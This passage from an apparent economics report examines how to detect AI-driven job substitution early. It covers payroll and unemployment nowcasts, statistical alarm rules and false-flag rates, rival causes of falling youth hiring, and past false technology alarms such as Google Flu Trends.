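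The ADP index was most useful at the start of the 2008 recession. By August 2008, official figures showed a loss of about 750,000 private jobs, while the ADP index showed a loss of about 1 million. The final count was 1.4 million. But the ADP index overestimated growth in every year from 2013 to 2017, and the official survey came closer to the final count in six of the ten years from 2008. The payroll processor's records were therefore a valuable supplement to the official survey but less reliable on their own.

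### The Chicago Fed's unemployment estimate

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes the most thoroughly tested nowcast of the current US labor market. It combines 13 series, including unemployment claims, Google searches, job postings from Indeed and Lightcast, and surveys of how easy people think it is to find a job (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026, *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*). For each series, it uses only what is known by the week that the official unemployment survey covers. The bank publishes one estimate 7 to 10 days before the official report and another a day or two before it.

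The model first estimates two flows: s, the rate at which employed people leave work, and f, the rate at which unemployed people stop being unemployed. If both stayed constant, the unemployment rate would settle at

u = s/(s + f)

For example, if s is 1.2% a month and f is 27%, unemployment settles at 4.3%. If f falls to 24%, it settles at 4.8% with no increase in layoffs. A second regression then uses changes in u to forecast the official rate, and its forecast stays close to no change unless the data are strong.

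In a test covering January 2018 to March 2026, the model's forecast missed the official rate by 0.14 percentage points on average. The consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg missed by 0.23, and a forecast of no change missed by 0.30. Most of the model's advantage came from the pandemic. In normal times it was about as accurate as the consensus, which matters for tracking AI because the changes AI has caused so far are small and slow.

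The nowcast relied heavily on claims. Without the Bloomberg forecast, the average miss rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 points. It rose to 0.27 when Brave and colleagues also removed the two claims series and the government's hiring and layoff rates, and they attribute most of that loss to the claims. Job postings, searches and opinion surveys did not make up for the missing administrative records.

The model also separates weak hiring from layoffs. Almost 80% of the rise in the unemployment rate since early 2023 came from the fall in the job-finding rate. We would expect this pattern if AI reduced hiring before it caused layoffs, but the model doesn't include occupations, so it can't distinguish the effect of AI from that of high interest rates.

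### Testing with the data of the time

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date. A test of an alarm has to use vintages, because revised data include corrections that nobody had when the alarm would have sounded. Brave and colleagues repeated their test with original releases where they could find them. The average miss rose only from 0.14 to 0.15 points. The root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, rose from 0.24 to 0.31, so the test on revised data had understated the largest misses.

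Payroll figures are revised much more than the unemployment rate. On December 4, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists expected a gain of 92,000. The same report lowered the figures for the previous two months by a total of 135,000. The December post in Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) series puts the average revision between the first and third release at 53,000 jobs in 2025, so November's loss could easily be revised to a gain.

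The early series can also mislead. On September 24, Berger noted that initial claims had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row and that continued claims were falling again, and he predicted a good jobs report. The October post in Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) series reports 29,000 new jobs against an expected 89,000, and a downward revision of 81,000 to the previous two months. The low claims correctly indicated that layoffs were rare, but claims don't measure hiring.

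The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes a larger correction once a year, when it compares the March results of its monthly payroll survey with the tax records that nearly all employers must file. The survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). The agency's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overcounted jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. The final figure was 862,000, according to Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* (2026).

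The agency spreads the correction evenly over the preceding year. For the year to March 2025, that lowers job growth by about 72,000 a month. A researcher who tests an alarm on today's file would see a weaker labor market in late 2024 than officials saw at the time.

The correction for March 2026 was much smaller, at −79,000, or 0.1% of employment, but larger errors in individual industries partly offset each other in that total. Continuum Economics lists corrections of −155,000 in retail and +135,000 in transport and warehousing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) explains that sampling error is larger at more detailed levels. State figures have the same problem, and their average correction was 0.4% in the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (State and Area)* (2026).

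ADP's records need vintages too, even though employers rarely correct them, because missing job titles can be filled in from later months. Recruits who had no title in November 2022 have had years to get one, unlike those in the latest month, so the latest count may miss some young recruits and exaggerate the decline. Less exposed jobs have the same problem, so the gap between the two groups should be less distorted than the count itself.

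Language models add another way for the outcome to leak into a forecast, because it may appear in their training text. Osborn and colleagues asked language models to forecast Indeed's postings for 55 sectors in 2024 and 2025, and gave them only earlier data. That keeps the outcomes out of the prompt but not out of the training text, so the safest test is to forecast something that hasn't happened yet.

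### From one total to 700 occupations

The US has about 700 detailed occupations with usable employment data. ADP's dashboard panel started with 4.6 million workers who had occupation codes. About 7% of ADP's workers are aged 22 to 25, so a panel of that size would include roughly 320,000 of them, an average of 460 per occupation.

If 3% of a group's jobs fill each month and each hire is independent of the others, chance alone makes the monthly number of hires vary by about its square root. The last column shows how large a one-third drop in hiring would be relative to that noise:

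| Workers in the group | Expected hires a month | Noise | Noise as a share of hires | A one-third drop, in multiples of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 55 | 2% | 18 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17 | 6% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 5.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 460 | 14 | 3.7 | 27% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3 | 1.7 | 58% | 0.6 |

A one-third drop is obvious within a month in the largest group but undetectable in the smallest. Actual hiring is even noisier because employers often recruit in batches.

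Even a comparison across all occupations at once has trouble detecting effects of a plausible size. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 across 686 occupations. Surveyed workers say that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If all of that time had become job cuts, then on the simplest assumption about who saves it, employment would have fallen by an extra 1.2% to 1.4% for each standard deviation of additional AI use. The paper estimates a fall of 0.7%, with a range from a 2.2% fall to a 0.8% rise. The data are therefore consistent both with no substitution and with every saved hour becoming job losses. The standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller to rule out the second possibility.

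Pooling reduces the noise by borrowing information from similar occupations. A common method takes a weighted average of the occupation's own figure and the average of its neighbors:

estimate = W × own figure + (1 − W) × neighbors' average

W = V/(V + N)

V is the variance of the true changes among similar occupations, and N is the variance of the noise in the occupation's own figure. Suppose hiring of paralegals falls by 30% in a month while similar occupations average a 5% fall. If the noise is 18 points and true changes typically differ by 10 points, W is 0.24 and the estimate is an 11% fall. After a year of the same readings, the noise in the average shrinks to about 5 points, W rises to 0.79 and the estimate is a 25% fall, so pooling discounts a sustained fall much less than a single bad month.

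Pooling works better across occupations with similar tasks than across a broad official category such as office and administrative support, where exposure to AI varies so much that pooling would blur its effect. Pooling programmers with developers also prevents a change of job title from looking like a job loss. But if AI replaces workers in only one occupation of a group, pooling delays detection of the loss.

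### When a run of bad months becomes a signal

An alarm that looks at one month at a time misses slow declines. A cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − k)

Here d(t) is the month's shortfall in hires as a multiple of the usual noise, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The rule raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, h. A good month reduces S but can't take it below zero, so years of strong hiring don't hide a later fall.

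Take an invented occupation with 1,000 young workers, where employers normally hire 30 a month and the noise is 5.5. From month 4 onward, AI cuts hiring by about a fifth. With k at 0.5 and h at 4, the rule works like this:

| Month | Hires | Shortfall, d | Running sum, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 33 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
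| 6 | 21 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 25 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 22 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 26 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 4.7 (alarm) |

The alarm sounds in the seventh month of weaker hiring, although no single month was as much as two noise units below normal. The rule should count hires rather than the hiring rate, because the rate recovers as the workforce shrinks. The expected 30 hires should also be adjusted for the season and for national hiring, since a recession would otherwise set off hundreds of alarms at once.

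For one occupation with steady hiring, this rule would produce a false alarm about once every 28 years. Across 700 occupations, that means about 25 false alarms a year. Raising h from 4 to 5 cuts them to about 9 a year, but lengthens the average delay from about 8 months to 10 when hiring falls by one noise unit. At h = 6, there are about 3 false alarms a year and the delay is about a year.

### Why most flags would be wrong

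Suppose AI has begun to replace workers in 10 of the 700 occupations. Suppose also that a monthly test meets normal research standards, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of flagging an occupation where nothing has happened. The test would correctly flag 8 of the 10 affected occupations (0.80 × 10) and wrongly flag about 35 of the other 690 (0.05 × 690). Only 8 of the about 43 flags (19%) would be right.

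False flags are a problem because real effects are rare. If AI had affected 70 occupations, the same test would correctly flag 56 of them and wrongly flag 32 others, so 64% of the flags would be right. An alarm is therefore least reliable when substitution is just beginning, which is when an early warning is most valuable.

A stricter test flags fewer unaffected occupations but misses more affected ones. These are the expected results for the same 10 occupations and the same amount of data:

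| Chance of flagging an unaffected occupation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 34.5 | 19% |
| 1% | 5.6 | 6.9 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 80% |
| 0.007% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 95% |

The last row uses a threshold of 5% divided by 700, a traditional correction that keeps the chance of any wrong flags at about 5%. It flags only one of the ten affected occupations.

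False-discovery control is an in-between option that limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. The standard procedure ranks the occupations from smallest to largest p-value, which is the chance of seeing a fall at least that large if nothing had changed. With a limit of 20%, it compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.20/700, the next with 2 × 0.20/700, and so on, then flags every occupation up to the last one that passes. In the example above, the result is about the same as in the 0.1% row, with around three correct flags and fewer than one wrong.

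The 0.1% test takes longer to raise an alarm, because it needs about two and a half times as much data to again find 8 of the 10 affected occupations. If the original test used six months of hiring records, the stricter one would need 15.

Repeating the test every month makes this harder, because false detections accumulate. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for monitoring many series at once, describes procedures that control the share of false detections over time. Some of these procedures raise their thresholds as monitoring continues, so they can be slow to detect late changes. That makes them a poor fit for AI, which will probably reach some occupations years after others.

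A simpler option is a persistence rule, which ignores a flag unless it appears three months in a row. If the months were independent, only about one unaffected occupation a year would pass this test, compared with 35 false flags every month without it. An affected occupation would take almost five months on average to pass, compared with little more than one month to be flagged once. The reduction in false flags is worth that delay.

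But the reduction in false flags depends on the months being independent. Successive year-over-year changes overlap heavily, so a false flag tends to recur the next month. If 85% of false flags carried over from one month to the next, about 25 of the 35 would remain in the third month. A persistence rule should therefore use separate monthly counts of hires instead of annual changes.

None of these methods can identify the cause of a fall. In the example, hiring was steady in the 690 other occupations, but suppose it had fallen in 30 of them because of interest rates or budget cuts. The 5% test would flag 24 of those 30, along with 8 occupations affected by AI and 33 where hiring was steady, so only 12% of the flags would be due to substitution. Stricter thresholds and longer waits don't help with those 24, because the falls are real.

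### No nowcast of substitution yet

No published nowcast appears to estimate AI substitution by occupation. The Chicago Fed's nowcast covers the whole country, Osborn and colleagues forecast postings by sector, and the Canaries Dashboard tracks employment in exposed occupations but doesn't estimate how much of the change AI caused.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) is closer in subject but not in method. It projects displacement from an exposure score that combines the share of a workflow that AI agents can complete, their performance on benchmarks and the speed of business adoption. It also estimates that adoption in the San Francisco Bay Area is 6 to 12 months ahead of Seattle, Austin and Boston, and 18 months ahead of New York. That lead would be useful for an alarm, since job losses in the Bay Area could warn the other cities. But the projections start from exposure,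 so they aren't evidence that exposure has led to job losses.

The main obstacle is that no agency counts the jobs AI has replaced, so no one could check whether a nowcast of substitution was right. The Chicago Fed, by contrast, learns every month how far its forecast was from the official unemployment rate and can use the error to improve its model.

Researchers could instead nowcast a figure that will eventually exist, such as hires by occupation in states that add occupation to their wage records. They could then separately study the cause in occupations where hiring fell. Meng and Chen argue that employment trackers would be more informative if they also reported how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. Researchers could then tell whether an alarm about falling hiring came from an occupation where AI use had surged or from one where hardly anyone used it.

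### Policy thresholds

Two AI companies have proposed tying government action to labor-market figures. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger and describes three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. At the first level it proposes measures such as investment accounts for workers in exposed occupations, and at the second it adds longer unemployment benefits and rules to manage the pace of job losses.

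The unemployment rate has advantages as a trigger. The public understands it, it comes out every month, and the government revises it much less than payrolls. A rule that paid benefits whenever payrolls fell would have started paying on December 4 because of a reported loss of 6,000 jobs, which revisions could change by many times that amount within two months.

But unemployment would be a very late signal of substitution. If young people's exposed jobs had disappeared nationally at the rate in ADP's data, and every lost job had left someone unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than half a point. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, so even with that rise it would still be well below Anthropic's first level.

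Anthropic also acknowledges that the existing triggers for longer unemployment benefits can come late and vary between states. It suggests watching wages, underemployment and labor force participation too. It recommends a small government unit to flag early signals, and that unit would have to deal with false alarms.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a more specific trigger. Quartz reports that income support, wage insurance and cash payments would start automatically when measures of AI-related job displacement crossed set limits, and wind down as the labor market recovered. This trigger would respond earlier and more precisely than one based on the national unemployment rate, but nobody yet has the measure of displacement it requires.

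The Searchlight Institute, a US policy group, objects for a different reason. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes the plan's proposed help for workers displaced in particular industries. It compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, whose restrictive rules kept many workers from getting help. Benefits for anyone who loses a job would avoid this problem. They would also make false alarms about AI matter much less, since a laid-off worker needs income whatever the cause. Measures aimed at AI itself, such as limits on how fast firms may replace staff, do need evidence that AI caused the job losses.

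How reliable an alarm has to be depends on the response it triggers. With 35 wrong flags for every 8 right ones, acting on all of them is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct response is more than about 4.3 times the harm of a mistaken one. A request for an employer's hiring records could easily meet that standard, but a restriction on AI use in a whole occupation probably wouldn't.

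## Other causes and past false alarms

A fall in hiring may be real but have a cause other than AI. In ADP's payroll records, young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs. But other things also affected those jobs after 2021. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, a pandemic hiring boom ended, many firms kept remote work, a change in US tax law made software development more expensive, and employers in general hired more cautiously.

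### When the decline began

Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) argues that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to decline too early for AI to be the main cause. Lightcast's US postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Both economists work at Google, which has an interest in the answer. But *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also puts the start of the decline before the release.

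Iscenko and Curto Millet doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the decline in young people's employment among software engineers and customer service workers, the Stanford study's two main examples, had happened by June 2023. OpenAI began letting other companies build ChatGPT into their software in March 2023, and it launched a business version with data protection that August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of US firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

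The "almost half" figure is out of date because Iscenko and Curto Millet critiqued the first version of the Stanford study, from August 2025. The gap has since widened, so the part that came before June 2023 is now a smaller share of it.

They attribute the fall in employment to the delayed effect of a hiring freeze, which shrinks the youngest group fastest. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. By the end of the year, nobody is 22 and everyone who was 25 has turned 26, so the group aged 22 to 25 is a quarter smaller. Groups in their thirties and forties stay the same size because as many people age into them as out of them.

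A milder slowdown can have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the young group leaves it each month, 3% by leaving their employers and 2% by turning 26, and new hires replace them all. If hires and departures from employers then both fall by a third, the two changes cancel out for older workers, but the young group shrinks by about 14% over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. In occupations that people enter at 18, the young group holds steady as long as enough 21-year-olds keep aging into it. The same slowdown in all occupations could therefore open a gap of about 14 points between jobs that need a degree and jobs that don't, even if AI had no effect.

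Aging could account for part of the 19%, but it can't explain all of it, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Iscenko and Curto Millet, and the New York Fed economists, also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect junior postings to fall more. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Lightcast classifies many entry-level jobs as intermediate.

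Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede part of the argument about timing in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, because their firm-adjusted decline becomes significant only in 2024. AI could much more easily explain a decline that started in 2024, since businesses had by then had several months to try tools made for them. But the estimate predates the study's August 2026 revision, which made the firm-adjusted results less stable, so the date is uncertain too.

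Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks reached opposite conclusions from the same kind of data. Both teams used Lightcast postings and an exposure measure from Anthropic. The New York Fed team compared highly exposed occupations with all others and found that the gap in postings opened before 2022, did not clearly change course after ChatGPT's release and stopped widening after 2023. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry in Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. Each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate was associated with a drop in postings of 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. They found similar results nationwide.

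Both results may be right. Comparing jobs within an industry removes the effect of a slump that hits all of technology or finance. If exposed industries began to recover after 2023 while employers within them advertised fewer automatable jobs, the national gap could stay flat as the gap within industries widened. Dodini and Smith also estimate that AI had a small overall effect, reducing total Texas postings by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

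### Interest rates

Interest rates are the best-supported rival explanation for the early decline. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* reports that the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and that postings for AI-exposed jobs began to fall just as the increases started. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

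Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explained their result. They used estimates by Gregor Zens and two co-authors of how employment in each occupation responds to rates, and found that AI-exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to them. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Controlling for rate sensitivity changed their estimate for young workers only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

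Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same work by Zens to support the opposite point, that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate. The two readings are compatible if "easy to automate" mostly means routine work that older machines could do, not the writing and analysis that language models do.

The Stanford test is weak, as its authors partly acknowledge. The sensitivity estimates come from interest rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and don't separate young workers from older ones. They could easily miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on a software company that relied on cheap capital. If the control measures the wrong thing, adding it to the regression would leave the result unchanged even if interest rates matter.

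Interest rates stabilized after 2023 and then fell, yet the payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Hiring can take a year or more to respond to rates, but a shock that ended in 2023 should not still be widening the gap in 2026. Using the Census Bureau's linked wage files, *You're (not) Hired* attributes at most a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to the rate changes. Interest rates probably explain much of the decline in 2022 and 2023 but little of what has happened since.

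### The end of the pandemic boom

Employment in exposed jobs also had further to fall, because many of them could be done from home during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen 30 points, which reversed the rise and left it 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

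The 19% is measured from November 2022, when the relative position of exposed jobs was already back at its earlier level. It therefore excludes the correction of the boom, so these figures don't mean that the correction makes up nearly half of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction should have stopped at that level, but the decline continued for more than three years.

The decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The drop was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and 17 points over the next 43 months, or about 0.4 a month. A cause that began before 2022 may still be operating, or a new cause may have replaced it at about the right time to keep the pace steady.

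Data on graduates also suggest that the decline began before ChatGPT. Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that, months before its release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were taking fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had. An earlier AI tool probably doesn't explain this, because the obvious candidate, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, became publicly available only in June 2022 and was of little use to lawyers or office staff. The same classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, so the problem was not specific to AI-exposed work.

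### Education

Controlling for education weakens the payroll result more than any other control. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18 points to 9. This estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is compatible with effects from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 1. Education and exposure are so closely related that the data can hardly separate their effects. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

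It's unclear which estimate to prefer, because education may be a separate cause or part of how AI affects employment. If the pandemic harmed students' learning, or employers wanted fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the 9-point estimate is closer to the truth. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in college, it would reduce employment most in occupations full of graduates, and comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates would remove much of the effect we want to measure.

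In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen by similar amounts at every level of AI exposure, which looks like a general slump in graduate hiring. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment has grown in the least exposed jobs and fallen in the most exposed. A shortage of graduate jobs can't explain this split, which extends to workers up to age 30.

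Frank and colleagues tested more directly whether AI has made college knowledge less valuable. They used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly sooner and earned slightly more than others, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had replaced their knowledge. But graduates choose their own courses, so the coursework may not have caused these differences. The extra pay for entering an occupation highly exposed to AI shrank by about 70% after the release, which fits the AI explanation better.

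### Remote work

Remote work could hurt beginners because managers find it harder to train people they rarely see. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, set this out in a model of what a junior employee is worth to a firm. In simplified notation,

V = (p − w + λS) / (r + λ + δ)

Here p is what the junior produces in a year, minus the cost of the time senior staff spend supervising, and w is the junior's pay. λ is the rate at which juniors become senior, S is what a senior employee is worth to the firm, r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

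Suppose p exceeds w by $3,000, S is $60,000, λ is 0.25, r is 0.05 and δ is 0.2. Then V is 18,000/0.5, or $36,000. If remote work adds $2,000 to the cost of supervision and slows learning so that λ falls to 0.2, V falls to 13,000/0.45, or about $28,900. In the model, firms hire juniors in proportion to V, so junior hiring falls by about a fifth even though none of their work has been automated.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million hires from online résumés and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to test whether remote work or AI better explains the fall in the junior share of new hires. Occupations that suit remote work are largely the same ones that are exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When each measure is tested separately, an increase of two standard deviations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by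 2025. When both are in the same regression, the remote-work effect stays about the same, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and often becomes statistically insignificant.

They also found that, among firms with similar exposure to AI and remote work, those that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 hired a smaller share of juniors in 2023 to 2025. This is better evidence than the scores because it is based on what employers did. It still doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause, because other research suggests that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

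Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different answer from payroll records. When they controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, their 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suggest that the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use résumés and job postings instead of payrolls. Lambert and Schindler also define "junior" by a seniority label from Revelio Labs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age.

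Jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home can help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. In the classification that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, these include bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment has also grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher. Remote work can't easily explain that, so it is unlikely to be the only cause, at least at ADP's clients.

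Remote work may explain much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in March 2026, up from 3.6% in March 2019 (New York Fed, 2026). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) attributes 64% of the rise among young graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024 to remote work. That share is a rough estimate based on how much worse young people have done in jobs that suit remote work. The rise was small, from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so 64% of it is only about 0.4 percentage points.

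Emanuel's evidence from one Fortune 500 company is more persuasive. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. When the offices reopened, it went back to hiring them, except on teams spread across several locations. Neither interest rates nor AI would have affected the two kinds of team so differently.

Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports similar findings for pay. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

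Remote work and AI could also act together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier for AI to do later. If so, a regression that separates the effects of remote work and AI would be misleading, because the jobs that went remote would also be the first in which AI could replace people.

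### Taxes and a general slowdown in hiring

From the 2022 tax year, US firms had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years. Under the old rule, a company that spent all of its $1 million revenue on developers' salaries had no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only 10% of those salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21% rate.

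Frank and colleagues list the loss of the immediate tax deduction for research as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. It could hardly explain the decline among customer service representatives, and the payroll gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, yet the gap kept widening over the following year. The tax change may have hurt young developers, especially at startups, but it can't account for the wider pattern.

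A general slowdown in hiring is harder to rule out. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which firms keep their staff but add few people. This affects new graduates much more than people who already have jobs, because graduates depend on new openings. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) also attributes graduates' difficulties to a low hiring rate. It reports that only about 10% of young graduates work in the technology industry, so a technology slump alone could not explain those difficulties.

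The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) estimates how much five factors, including total job openings and openings that ask for AI skills, contributed to changes in young people's employment. The share of recent college graduates with a job fell by 3.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Fewer job openings accounted for a fall of 2.6 points, and demand for AI skills accounted for a fall of 0.8 points.

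Together, the five factors predict a fall of only about 1.1 points, a third of the actual one, because some of them, mainly changes in manufacturing employment, pushed the other way. The AI measure also counts employers who want people with AI skills, who may not be using AI instead of people. And if a firm doesn't advertise a junior post because AI does the work, the method counts the missing advertisement as part of the general slowdown.

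### Three alarms about jobs

Past warnings that technology or trade would eliminate many jobs help show how such signals fail. In November 2002, the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. In 2007, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder used official job descriptions to score how easily people in other countries could do each occupation's work. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs could move abroad within a decade or two, but stressed that this was not a forecast of how many would.

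Computer programmers and software engineers (the official list's term for developers at the time) together held about as many US jobs in 2005 as in 2000. The number of programmers alone fell by about a quarter, which seemed to confirm the fear that software jobs were disappearing. But the dot-com crash came at the start of that period, and the number of software engineers grew by roughly a fifth.

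In 2019, the economist Adam Ozimek checked employment in the 26 occupations with available data that Blinder had rated most likely to move abroad. Over about a decade, 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk, and the group had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs overall. The next most vulnerable group had gained more than 1.5 million. Blinder's scores were a reasonable guide to which jobs people could do from anywhere, but most employers didn't move those jobs overseas.

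In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels and nine measures of the skills each job requires. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and they classed those above 70% as high risk.

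"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation and telemarketers 99%. Over the next decade, US employers added about 20 million workers to their payrolls, and the number of accountants and auditors grew by about a quarter. The number of telemarketers fell by more than half, so the scores had some predictive value, but they gave no dates and didn't account for changes in demand for the work.

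Two checks would have exposed the weakness early. The researchers could have scored occupations as they were in 1990 and tested whether the high-risk ones shrank over the next twenty years. They could also have examined individual workers' tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn did this for the OECD in 2016 and estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, because most people in "automatable" occupations also had tasks that machines couldn't do. Exposure scores for language models rely on similar job descriptions, so the same checks apply to them.

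Bank tellers are a subtler case, because cash machines did take over their main task. In 1995, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of US tellers would fall by about 27% between 1994 and 2005. Instead it rose slightly, to about 600,000. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, but that branches had become cheaper to run and banks had opened 43% more of them. Together, these changes would leave 0.65 × 1.43, or 0.93, times as many tellers, so growth in branches made up for most of the drop in tellers per branch.

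The projection failed because it didn't allow for growth in the number of branches, which a count of branches alongside tellers would have shown. The number of tellers later fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2023, as customers moved to their phones and banks closed branches. An alarm in 1995 would have been about 15 years too early, and a different technology caused the eventual decline.

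### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a nowcast launched in 2008, failed in a different way. It estimated how many US doctor visits were for flu-like illness, one to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the figures. Google's engineers tested 50 million common search terms against 1,152 past data points and kept the 45 that fit best. The estimates tracked the official data closely at first.

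With so many candidate terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by chance, often because they were popular in winter. The model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009 because it came outside the usual flu season. After Google revised the model, it began to overestimate, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

In 2014, David Lazer and three colleagues showed that Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, had overestimated it in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple forecast based only on the CDC's figures from previous weeks. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23, so the searches were useful, but only as a supplement to official data. Google stopped publishing the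 estimates in 2015.

Google Flu Trends drifted when people changed what they searched for and Google changed how its search engine suggested terms. Google could have caught the drift within months by comparing the model with a simple forecast every week. Errors that nearly always go in the same direction are also a warning, because chance errors would go both ways. Labor market indicators that depend on one company's platform, such as Indeed's postings index, need the same checks.

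### Telephone operators

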